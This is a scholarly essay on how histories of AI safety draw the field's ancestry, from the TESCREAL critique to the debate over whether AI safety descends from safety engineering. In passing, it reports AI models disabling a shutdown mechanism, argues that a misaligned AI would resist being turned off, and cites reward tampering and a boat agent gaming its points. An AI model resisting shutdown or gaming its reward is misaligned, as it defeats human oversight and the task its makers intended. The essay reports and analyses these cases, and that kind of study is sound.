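Gebru and Torres then trace the lineage through singularitarianism (the expectation of an intelligence explosion), cosmism (the ambition to colonise and re-engineer the universe), the Rationalists, effective altruism and longtermism. The initials of the seven movements spell TESCREAL. They began using the acronym as shorthand, because they could hardly mention Bostrom without listing most of the movements he had been close to. The most direct link they draw between these movements and AGI is Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who, in Torres's account, named AGI in 2007. Gebru said she had expected the influence of eugenics to be subtle and was surprised by how direct it was.

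The personal connections are solid. Muehlhauser's own narrative places Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel in the Extropians' early online discussions. But Gebru and Torres also claim that the eugenicists' prejudices were passed down through the same lineage, and that this is why today's systems harm marginalised people. Shared ancestry alone cannot establish that. The medical program that underestimated Black patients' needs did so because its developers measured illness by past spending, a mistake that can be explained without any eugenicist influence.

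Ozy Brennan replied to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, which had also published Piper's field guide. Brennan accepts that the people grouped under the label have something real in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that AI will soon transform the world, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs under the label as holding all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to cause extinction in 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. Those who worry about AI generally expect advanced systems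 well before 2100, which also counts against Ahmed's essay, where the danger is hundreds of years away.

Most of this answers Torres's other writings and leaves the claim about eugenics largely unanswered. But Brennan restates the usual boundary between AI safety and ordinary software, remarking that people can turn off a badly malfunctioning program until they work out how to debug it, while a misaligned AI would resist being turned off. Hospitals could have switched off the Therac-25 at any time, but they trusted its manufacturer and kept using it.

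### The same ancestors with a different moral

Both studies keep much of Muehlhauser's line of descent, with the people who worried about existential risk at its centre. Neither goes back as far as Butler, since Gebru and Torres start with twentieth-century eugenicists and Ahmed and colleagues start in the early 2000s. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* called Gebru and Torres's acronym "a compact intellectual history" because it lists the movements in chronological order. Gebru and Torres draw a different moral from Muehlhauser's, presenting his pioneers as the heirs of eugenicists. A later essay that draws on Ahmed's study, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, brings in Wiener's 1960 article on automation, but quotes it on machines coming to dominate people. Neither study counts accident researchers among the field's ancestors.

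The identity explanation doesn't easily account for this agreement. If the line of descent were mainly a flattering story, we would expect hostile scholars to want to replace it. They kept it, which suggests that it is a roughly accurate record of influence. Yudkowsky did learn from Vinge and argue with the Extropians, and a history of influence can leave out people who had none. But the scholars' accounts aren't fully independent of the community's, because Torres spent years in the longtermist community, and Ahmed and colleagues studied material that its members had produced.

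An account of the movement's ancestry can also be useful to its critics. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that the movement felt like an obstacle to doing her own job, and a shameful ancestry helps her case against it, as a distinguished one helps its members. If a history were suspect because it was useful to the person telling it, Gebru's would be suspect too.

### Hero worship and its critics

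The community's own reactions to Muehlhauser's narrative are better evidence about identity. The narrative has a long passage on Yudkowsky, which describes his score in a childhood talent search and the page of a Vinge book that made him a believer in the singularity. Muehlhauser adds that Good's paragraph on ultraintelligent machines had changed his own outlook in a very similar way. He apologises for covering Yudkowsky, his colleague, in more detail than Bostrom or the economist Robin Hanson.

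Vinge and Good appear in the narrative partly as writers whose work led readers to join the community, and accident reports probably led few people to do so. This supports the identity explanation fairly directly.

Several readers disliked the result. One laughed at the heading "Eliezer Yudkowsky" and wrote that such treatment was exactly why outsiders accused them of worshipping him. Another compared the tone to a high-school textbook's account of George Washington. A third objected to a boast that one of the group's mailing lists had hosted some of "the most advanced work in decision theory anywhere in the world". Muehlhauser seems to have taken the criticism to heart. In the current narrative, that work is "interesting" instead of "advanced", and "exceptionally" is gone from "exceptionally bright kid", a phrase a reader had quoted. One reader reported that the narrative had reduced their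 hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent, the effect Muehlhauser hoped for when he defended the companion timeline to Wei Dai.

Another reader asked Muehlhauser to describe Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because people were dismissing AI risk as science fiction. This is the clearest example in the thread of someone wanting an ancestor because he seemed respectable. The narrative still introduces him as "Novelist Vernor Vinge".

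One suggested addition, a 1949 passage by the British computing pioneer Douglas Hartree, came close to safety engineering. It described a calculation that unexpectedly produced negative numbers. A human operator would have adjusted sensibly, almost without thinking, but a machine with no instructions for negative numbers could not. Hartree concluded that programmers must take a "machine's-eye view" and try to foresee everything that could go wrong. Leveson would call the missing instructions a requirements error. The reader who found the passage recommended it as an opening quotation for one of Yudkowsky's papers on human values. This fits the community's habit of measuring old writers against its own leader, but it also shows that members could welcome an engineer's work once one of them had come across it.

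### The proposal to speak of "AI accidents"

Around 2017, Lee Sharkey posted *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* on a forum for effective altruists. Sharkey suggested that the community talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents".

"AI risk" can mean any danger from AI, but people in the field often used it to mean a catastrophe caused by a misaligned machine. Sharkey thought this started needless quarrels, because a sceptic who worried about self-driving cars would seem to deny "AI risk" altogether. Sharkey pointed out that engineers speak of bridge collapses, never of "bridge risk". The word "accident" covers events of any size, and Sharkey's examples include a car crash, the flash crash of 2010, a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner, and Bostrom's paperclip machine. If people spoke of accidents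 instead, sceptics and believers would disagree only about how large an accident to plan for, and civil servants could raise the largest ones without seeming to talk about science fiction.

Sharkey also looked for the origins of the phrase and found Minsky's 1984 warning about servants who misread a wish, a forum comment from 2010, and a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn said in pessimistic moments that he felt more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The formal definition came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Sharkey wanted the field to adopt the word "accident", but traced it to AI and the field's own community, and cited nothing by Perrow, Leveson or any other accident researcher.

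One reader objected that "AI accidents" suggested robots bumping into things, and feared that ordinary computer scientists would relabel their projects to attract safety funding, as chemists had done with nanotechnology. Students opening an AI safety journal would not know whether to expect robot mishaps or the alignment problem. Another reader thought it slightly dishonest to win people over with the broad aim of preventing accidents when the real concern was the specific one held by Bostrom and MIRI.

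A third reader argued that "accident" was the wrong word, because accidents are departures from a system's normal behaviour, while a misaligned AI does its damage by behaving normally. This is a version of the argument that alignment is a different problem, but it relies on an idea of accidents that Perrow and Leveson had long disputed.

The exchange is a problem for a simple version of the identity explanation. On the same page, members argued both that keeping ordinary accidents out would protect the field's funding and distinct purpose, and that letting them in would make the field look more like respectable engineering. Anyone who claims that the boundary served the community has to explain which of these interests prevailed and why.

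### Insularity

The community's separation from other researchers may matter more than its pride. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field whose members can train, find funding and publish without leaving their own institutions. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Some researchers publish first or mainly on LessWrong. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, they must earn the trust of existing members, even if they already work on alignment professionally.

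Specialists in natural language processing complained that newcomers studying the insides of language models ignore mainstream conferences and therefore tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. If AI safety researchers can overlook people who work on the same language models, they could easily overlook people who investigate ferry accidents.

Researchers' explanations for this separation have little to do with identity. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. When Krueger asked people outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already a colleague, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Such habits would keep people ignorant of accident research even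 if nobody cared about the field's image.

Outsiders also did some of the excluding. Krueger said that until recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Researchers whom universities did not want had good reason to build their own institutions. But *Epistemic Norms* points out that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, so a mistaken view can spread among people who vouch for one another.

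Members who use history to challenge the community's leaders also tend to draw on the community's own writing. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* uses old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists, first read to understand the movement's intellectual history, to question how reliable Yudkowsky's forecasts were. It criticizes a leader rather than revering him, but one would not expect to find accident research in those archives.

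### Whether a useful boundary is a wrong one

Even if the usual ancestry helps members of the field recruit, raise money and feel that they belong to something important, it does not follow that they should have included accident research, any more than Gieryn's anatomists should have admitted the phrenologists. Deciding whether a boundary is in the right place requires looking at the work on both sides.

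Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition, on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this definition clashes with how people in the field think and talk. Adopting it would greatly widen the field to include biased hiring programs and crashed cars. The case for or against widening the field would depend on whether these problems need similar methods, not on anyone's need for heroes.

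Identifiable harm is a better sign that a boundary is misplaced. The complaint about reinvented language methods is evidence of this kind, since it is that particular people wasted time because they lacked knowledge that already existed. To show the same for accident research, a critic would need a comparable case, such as an AI safeguard that failed in a way safety engineers had already documented.

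The identity explanation can explain much about whom the histories name first, but it doesn't explain why they leave out accident researchers. Muehlhauser began with Butler for readers of LessWrong and with Turing for academics. Piper chose Turing to answer critics who called the fear a fringe idea. These writers matched their first ancestor to their audience, much as Tyndall matched his description of science to his opponents. Yet accident researchers are missing from all of these versions, including the one for academics, who might have been impressed by them.

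### What each explanation predicts

Historians of AI safety might omit earlier writing on automation accidents because of principle, identity or unfamiliarity. If they are following a principle, they will judge every work by the same rule, no matter who wrote it. If they are serving the community's identity, they will favour its members and people whose standing reflects well on the field. If they are simply unfamiliar with accident research, they will miss works that nobody in the community has cited, whatever the content.

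These explanations often lead to the same answer, so the informative cases are those where they differ. The table applies them to three imaginary works under a rule like the one for Muehlhauser's timeline, which includes only new and significant ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe.

| Imaginary work | Principle | Identity | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1985 paper by an obscure safety engineer with a new argument that computers could seize control, which nobody in the community has cited | Included | Left out | Left out |
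| A much-cited forum post in which an admired member repeats an old idea about dangerous AI | Left out | Included | Included |
| A report on a factory accident that members have cited for years | Left out | Left out | Included |

Real cases are harder to interpret, mainly because authors with high standing also attract more citations. Dates can help to show whether historians omitted a work because they didn't know it or because its author lacked standing. A work they didn't know should enter the histories soon after somebody in the community cites it, whereas if standing was the obstacle, historians would go on omitting the work after reading it, until its author became someone worth claiming as a predecessor.

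A historian can also draw up a list of works first and then write a rule to fit it, in which case following the rule proves very little. An omission is more revealing when the missing work clearly meets the stated rule. Unfamiliarity with accident research does not rule out identity as a cause, since people may not have read it because they did not think its authors worth reading. The most useful evidence would be a historian of AI safety who demonstrably knew the accident literature and used it in other writing but left it out of the history, because ignorance could not explain that omission.

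## The critics' claim that AI safety continues older safety engineering

Some critics think that AI safety continues safety engineering, or ought to, and that histories tracing the field from Butler to Bostrom have obscured this, which they consider worse than an omission. This continuity charge combines four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The first is that AI safety grew out of safety engineering. The second is that it is a kind of safety engineering today, whatever its origins. The third is that the engineers' lessons apply to AI even if the two fields are unrelated. The fourth is that people in AI took the word "safety" from engineers and changed its meaning.

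| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it would mean for a history of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Descent: the field grew out of safety engineering | Early AI safety researchers who trained with safety engineers, cited them or adapted their methods | A history without the engineers gets the field's origins wrong |
| Membership: AI safety is a kind of safety engineering | A definition that fits what people call AI safety and works better than its rivals | The engineers belong in the story if the historian accepts the definition |
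| Relevance: the older lessons apply to AI | AI failures that engineers' existing knowledge explains or could have prevented | Nothing directly, since useful knowledge can come from an unrelated field |
| Appropriation: people in AI took the word "safety" and changed it | Terms with a settled engineering meaning that people in AI use in a weaker sense | A history of the field's vocabulary should include the engineers |

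### Descent

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe the field's "historical roots in systems engineering and safety practices". They worry that talk of existential risk has overshadowed decades of work on robust and reliable machines, and that it puts off researchers who want safe AI but do not share that concern. They reviewed the academic literature to find out what AI safety research consists of.

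On 1 November 2023 the critics searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from eleven influential papers. They then screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full and kept 383, about one in seven. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or concerned only one narrow application.

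The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, which are errors and unusual cases in the data that lead systems to make mistakes. The smallest group, on "undesirable behavior", covered systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms often occurred together and found four clusters, each of which they compare to an older field. They compare papers about people and society to safety work in aviation and medicine, and papers on safe reinforcement learning to control theory. They liken research on accurate classification to reliability engineering, and see a parallel between cybersecurity and research on inputs designed to fool a model.

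The review is good evidence that much research on safe AI has little to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence that this research descends from older safety engineering, because similar methods can arise independently. Two groups of engineers who want a machine to work in bad conditions will both test it in bad conditions, even if neither has read the other's papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mostly write that AI safety "mirrors" or "echoes" older practice, which describes a likeness rather than descent.

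A few of the critics' examples do show AI safety inheriting techniques from older fields. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and computer scientists used it on ordinary software and hardware before anyone applied it to AI. Some of the papers on safe learning use Lyapunov functions, which control engineers have long used to prove that a system will settle into a stable state. But AI researchers could have learned both techniques from computer science or control theory without reading anything about accidents.

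The choice of papers also limits what the review can show about the field's origins. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out online forums such as LessWrong and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge that this excludes a significant part of the field. MIRI and Bostrom's institute published much of their early work in such places. The review's rule against narrow applications, by contrast, may have hidden some of the influence of older safety engineering, because it removed papers in which that influence would have been easiest to see. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh later gave safe AI for electrical grids as an example of an excluded subject.

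The comparison with reliability engineering is also a problem for other critics. Leveson has spent much of her career arguing that reliable components do not make a safe system. If research on accurate classifiers is one of the main links between AI safety and older engineering, it connects AI safety to reliability engineering, the tradition she was arguing against.

### What maps of the literature can show

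In a later, larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. The ethics papers came from two conferences founded in 2018. The safety papers were the 383 from their earlier review and 1,397 more from the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. This time the sample included MIRI, Bostrom's institute, Anthropic and DeepMind. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

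Noise and outliers were the most common risk in the 2025 review. In the larger sample of safety papers, the most common was misspecification, which includes poor design choices and misleading tests. The choice of sources may not fully explain the difference, because the categories had also changed a little and the papers were newer. But if adding papers from a few dozen organisations can change a field's most common topic, conclusions about the field's origins drawn from its topics will depend on whose papers the researcher counts.

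The 2026 map also measures how similar the safety and ethics literatures are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how closely the lists matched. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers rose over the years, mostly because safety papers moved towards ethics. They suggest that the fields' interests may be converging, but also mention that scientists now write with AI tools, which make everybody's prose more alike. They warn elsewhere that one field can rediscover another's ideas without citing or learning from it, a caution that also applies to their earlier claim about systems engineering.

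Roytburg and Miller mapped collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that did not belong. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. The links between the communities also depended on very few people, with the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lying on 58 per cent of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

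The separation is real but less stark than the first figure suggests. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers counted as "mixed", because a single keyword from the other list was enough. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the best-connected 1 per cent still lay on about 53 per cent of the routes, compared with 58 per cent under the real labels. Most of that concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors.

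None of these studies compares AI safety with safety engineering. That comparison would require a third set of papers, for instance from SAFECOMP, a long-running conference on the safety of computer systems, and an examination of what AI safety researchers cited. If AI safety grew out of safety engineering, its earliest papers should cite engineers such as Leveson. If it borrowed from them later, those citations should be rare at first and then increase. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisy sign of who works with whom. That was sensible for their question, but whether AI safety descends from safety engineering depends on whose work its researchers read.

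Their data begin in 2020, so they could not test where the field came from. They simply write that AI safety originates with "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". The usual genealogy appears even in research that criticises the field for its isolation. For the community around MIRI, that genealogy is also better supported than descent from engineering, because Muehlhauser's narrative and its hostile counterparts document who influenced whom.

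### Membership

In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, recommended a sociotechnical approach to AI safety, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it. They described the approach as "inspired by a system safety approach from the discipline of safety engineering". They hoped it would unite researchers on bias and other ethical harms with researchers on extreme risks, since it could accommodate both.

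Harding and Kirk-Giannini find a stronger view in this passage, which they call the Engineering Conception: AI safety is by definition a branch of safety engineering. The passage does not quite go that far, but they are right that the stronger view needs an answer, because it would determine who belongs in the field.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that if "AI safety is safety engineering" means only that both try to prevent harm, the word "engineering" adds nothing. If it means more, then research must count as AI safety to the extent that it uses engineers' distinctive methods, such as identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is and reducing the risk. Much research passes this test. For example, the study of badly specified rewards, including OpenAI's boat that went round in circles collecting points, identifies a hazard. But the test excludes Bostrom's argument that almost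 any goal gives an intelligent machine a reason to seek power, philosophical work on what AI systems should value, and proposals to license AI models according to how much computing power went into training them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that all of these should count as AI safety, and they call research on whether AI would seek power central to the field.

The licensing example is weaker than the others. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, quotes Leveson's list of what system safety covers, which includes political processes, the legal system and the "certification and licensing of critical employees and systems". A proposal to license AI models therefore fits within the discipline. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves call safety engineering interdisciplinary and accept that it studies sociotechnical systems, so it is odd that they put licensing outside it.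 This objection does not affect the philosophical examples, since asking whether intelligent agents in general would seek power does not require a hazard analysis.

In place of the Engineering Conception, Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a simpler definition, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to reduce harm from AI. They think a good definition should explain why the field's main projects belong together and should help to reduce harm. They imagine three research communities. One funds projects solely according to how much harm they are likely to prevent, another favours work on future catastrophes, and the third favours engineering. They expect the first to do best because the other two would pass over good projects outside their preferred type. They would also like AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

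This comparison favours the first community from the start, because its members are assumed to know which projects will prevent the most harm. Real funders have to guess, and a narrow definition can keep familiar problems from crowding out a neglected one. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Yudkowsky makes the related complaint that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would reply that the problems often share a cause. A language model produces hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in the text it learned from.

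Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is much wider than the one behind Muehlhauser's timeline, but it would still leave out most accident research because it covers only harm from AI systems. It would exclude the Therac-25's hand-written program, the automatic controls that Bainbridge studied, and the reactors that Perrow wrote about. Only the Engineering Conception would include Perrow and Leveson in the field's history, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini give good reasons to reject it in its strict form.

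### Relevance

Critics can use actual failures to support the claim that older lessons apply to AI, which does not depend on the field's origins or on definitions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that helped set the field's technical agenda, sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of those categories with real cases.

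One category is safe exploration, which means that a system should not do harm while it is learning. Raji and Dobbe's main examples are cars. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the person supervising the car was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how the people supervising its cars had behaved on earlier trips, but they rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

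In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the driver. The car's system failed to distinguish the white side of the lorry from the sky. The driver, who was the safeguard against such errors, could have taken over at any moment but did not, and the investigators listed overreliance on automation among the causes. Accident researchers had already described this kind of failure. In 1983 Bainbridge explained why people are bad at watching an automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

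Raji and Dobbe's other cases are less convincing. Their example of harmful side effects is Netflix, which released viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations and faced a lawsuit over its customers' privacy. They use the case to argue that a company may know about a "side effect" and accept it because the harm falls on other people. This is a fair criticism of a category that assumes designers mean well, but it draws little on safety engineering.

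To illustrate the problem of oversight, the critics describe a cancer centre in Houston that spent $62 million over five years on an advisory tool built with IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept patients' records out of its training, so it was trained on guidelines and published studies. A new drug was then approved after trials on 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Experts rewrote the lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The project ended before any doctor relied on the tool for a real patient. The problem was that Watson needed more examples than medicine could supply, and recognising this does not require accident research.

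Raji and Dobbe chose cases that fitted the categories, so their paper cannot show how often such failures happen. The crashes show that a purely technical classification can miss what investigators consider most important, but not that anyone died because AI safety had a separate history. Engineers at Uber and Tesla, not researchers from MIRI or Bostrom's institute, built those cars, and *Concrete Problems* came out the month after the Tesla crash.

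In a 2025 paper, Dobbe applies the same approach to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. The experts define the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and they define the system to include the model and the software around it but not the people who use it. They conclude that no current method can reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. Dobbe replies that they have confused safety with reliability, a mistake Leveson has long warned against. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights stay safe because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system may be very accurate and still do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority.

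Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because engineers can only say what safety requires once they know where and how people will use a system, and a general-purpose system has no particular use. Gebru and Torres make a similar argument against artificial general intelligence (AGI). An engineer who tests a lift knows how many people it must carry and how far. Companies trying to build AGI promise a machine that can do almost anything for anyone, so nobody can list the conditions under which to test it. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a defined purpose instead, and Dobbe gives much the same advice for settings where mistakes could kill people.

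The argument is sound as an objection to certificates of safety, because no set of tests can show that a model is safe for every purpose, including purposes nobody has thought of. But tests can still show that a model is dangerous. When Schlatter and colleagues found that some models disabled a shutdown mechanism, they could recognise the hazard without a complete list of the models' uses. A hospital could also limit a general-purpose model to summarising patients' notes and analyse the risks of that task. This analysis would leave out whatever the model might do before any hospital had it, for example while its developer was testing it. An engineer in Leveson's tradition could treat the developer's offices as another place of use, with their own hazards.

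The lessons of accident research therefore do apply to AI, at least wherever people supervise a machine or an organisation decides how much risk to take, but this does not show that AI safety grew out of the engineers' work. Similarly, medical researchers rely on a statistical test that William Gosset devised while working for the Guinness brewery, but a history of medicine need not start with brewing.

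### Appropriation

The most hostile claim comes from people who work on safety-critical systems and object to how their vocabulary is now used. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of systems such as nuclear plants, now works at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established methods and terms with vague substitutes that make it easier to put AI into weapons and public infrastructure.

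Khlaaf and West use as their standard of comparison the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later worked on commercial nuclear power and helped create the formal analysis of technological risk. Starr held that experts could estimate a risk, but that in a democracy society should decide how much of it to accept. Starr proposed that a nuclear plant should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000, roughly what people accept in everyday life, and aimed for far less. Khlaaf and West point out that governments have agreed on no such limits for AI, and complain that the people who build and promote the technology have instead decided for themselves what is safe enough.

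Khlaaf and West also blame speculation about existential risk, together with fear of losing an arms race to China, for loosening the standards. This part of their argument is harder to accept. A 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next hundred years, spread evenly, is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for every person alive, which already reaches Starr's upper limit. Someone who believed in that risk and accepted Starr's limit would have to demand stricter rules for AI than almost anybody does now. Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, does demand them. The accusation better fits people who cite the danger and then argue for building the systems quickly, before China does.

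The case about vocabulary is stronger. Khlaaf and West list "safety", "safety cases" and "red-teaming" among the terms that have changed. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The idea came from the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. If a company published a "safety case" for a general-purpose model without naming a use or a setting, it would be appropriating the term in a fairly exact sense, because it would leave out the part that makes the argument possible to check. But Khlaaf and West allow that some people may be weakening the old principles "inadvertently", so a changed meaning does not prove a bad motive.

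Fearnley and Habli (2025), two other safety researchers, examine the same change in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* but do not condemn it. They borrow a theory from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It came to include new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act.

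Fearnley and Habli think that the meaning of "safety" has widened in discussions of AI. They start from a common industry definition, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. The word now also covers other kinds of harm, such as injustice and existential risk, and milder ones, such as low moods and loneliness among people who talk to chatbots. They attribute much of this change to the technology, because older machines could not serve as companions or spread propaganda to millions of people.

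Fearnley and Habli expect a wider idea of safety to have both good and bad effects. It encourages developers to look for harms that they used to ignore. It could even improve safety cases by forcing their writers to state which harms they have considered and for whom they have made the risk acceptable. Habli, who has studied safety cases for years, therefore sees an opportunity where Khlaaf and West see decay. The drawback is that the word "safety" becomes useless for making decisions if it covers everything. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the British government's 2023 AI summit that safety now included "pretty much all values under the sun".

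Khlaaf's supporters describe the change as a contraction. According to the notes for Computer Says Maybe's *Computer Says Kill*, a podcast interview with Khlaaf, the AI industry is trying to "redefine and shrink" the established field of safety. This description can be accurate even though the list of harms that people call safety problems has grown, because they may now ask for less evidence before calling a system safe.

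The theory of concept creep fits the order of events less well. According to the theory, people added existential risk to an engineering idea as AI advanced, but in the AI community the order was closer to the reverse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Krueger recalls writing in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential risk. For people who used the phrase this way, bias and loneliness were the additions, which explains why Yudkowsky can complain, much as Khlaaf does, that others are changing the word's meaning.

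Extinction also probably falls within the engineers' definition, since killing everyone harms people's health. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk includes more than death, such as a future in which people survive but no longer control their own lives. Those other outcomes are a new concern, but extinction differs from the engineers' usual concerns mainly in its scale and in how hard it is to estimate.

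### Whether the word was inherited or taken

Victor Zhenyi Wang, writing for Tech Policy Press, thinks there have been two ideas of safety all along. Wang compares two documents. In the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the White House asks developers to use data narrowly, accept independent audits and guard against discrimination. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was meant to stop AI models from causing mass deaths or enormous financial losses. A model could meet either document's standard and fail the other's. Wang traces the Blueprint's idea of safety to conventional safety science and the bill's to a "distinct intellectual history" that began with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

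According to Wang, neither group took the word "safety" from the other. The word is what sociologists call a boundary object, something that different groups can use together without agreeing on exactly what it means. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that futurists simply took the word from engineers, because "safety" is an ordinary English word that futurists did not need to learn from engineers. It applies less well to technical terms such as "safety case", which belong to identifiable groups.

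The two histories are partly connected, however. Wang's main evidence for the cybernetic tradition is Norbert Wiener. Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World*, also names Wiener as one of the founders of systems theory, on which she bases her own approach to accidents. If both traditions draw on Wiener, critics could defend a modest version of their claim, in which AI safety shares a source with system safety but did not develop from it.

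The stronger version of the claim that AI safety descends from safety engineering is hard to reconcile with the charge of appropriation. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for descent by pointing to methods and concerns that have stayed the same, while Khlaaf and West argue for appropriation by pointing to meanings that have changed. Evidence for either claim therefore weakens the other. This tension also affects Fearnley and Habli's argument. They justify measuring AI safety against the engineers' definition partly by citing Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's claim about historical roots, so their account of the widening cannot also serve as evidence for those roots.

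AI safety could both descend from safety engineering and have appropriated its language if the field began as engineering and later departed from it. But that would require an early period in which people in the field used "safety" as engineers do. The closest match is around 2015 and 2016, when people broadened "AI safety" to include car crashes, but Muehlhauser had already used the phrase in 2012 for the problem of controlling superintelligent machines. Krueger explains the later broadening as an attempt by people worried about extinction to sound more respectable, which supports a mild form of appropriation and counts against descent.

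The critics may also be describing different people. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review covers mostly peer-reviewed research on robustness and control, much of which could have been written without Bostrom's work. Khlaaf and West write about companies and organisations that influence how governments and armies use AI. The researchers in the first group may be continuing older engineering practice, while people in the second may be using its vocabulary loosely. Both groups' work can be called AI safety, but Muehlhauser and most of the historians who followed him wrote about a third, smaller community that began by worrying about superintelligence. The evidence of descent from safety engineering is weakest for this community.

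## Whether the histories follow their own rule for inclusion

An engineer's article belongs in a history of AI safety if it passes the historian's own test, even if the field did not grow out of safety engineering. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline has the clearest test, which is to include significant new ideas about "AI as a potential catastrophic risk". Most of the accident literature fails at least one reasonable reading of that test, but Wiener's 1960 essay on automation passes them all, and some writing from the 1980s on computers and nuclear war comes close.

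The phrase can be read in three ways. On a stakes reading, a machine only has to be capable of causing a catastrophe, however simple it is. On an intelligence reading, the machine must do something people would call intelligent. On a goal reading, the harm must come from the machine's pursuit of a goal, usually one its makers stated badly or never intended.

The works Muehlhauser chose fit these readings unevenly. The novel *Colossus* (1966) fits all three, since a military supercomputer improves itself and takes control of the planet. Butler foresaw intelligent machines ruling people, but only because people kept improving them, and he gave the machines no particular goal. Minsky's 1984 warning about servants who misread a wish is about goals, but the result need not be catastrophic. Muehlhauser lists Minsky only as further reading under an older entry.

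### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Writing on accidental nuclear war is the hardest case for the timeline, because it concerns automation that could have killed millions of people. Much of it responded to false alarms at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters that watched for Soviet missiles.

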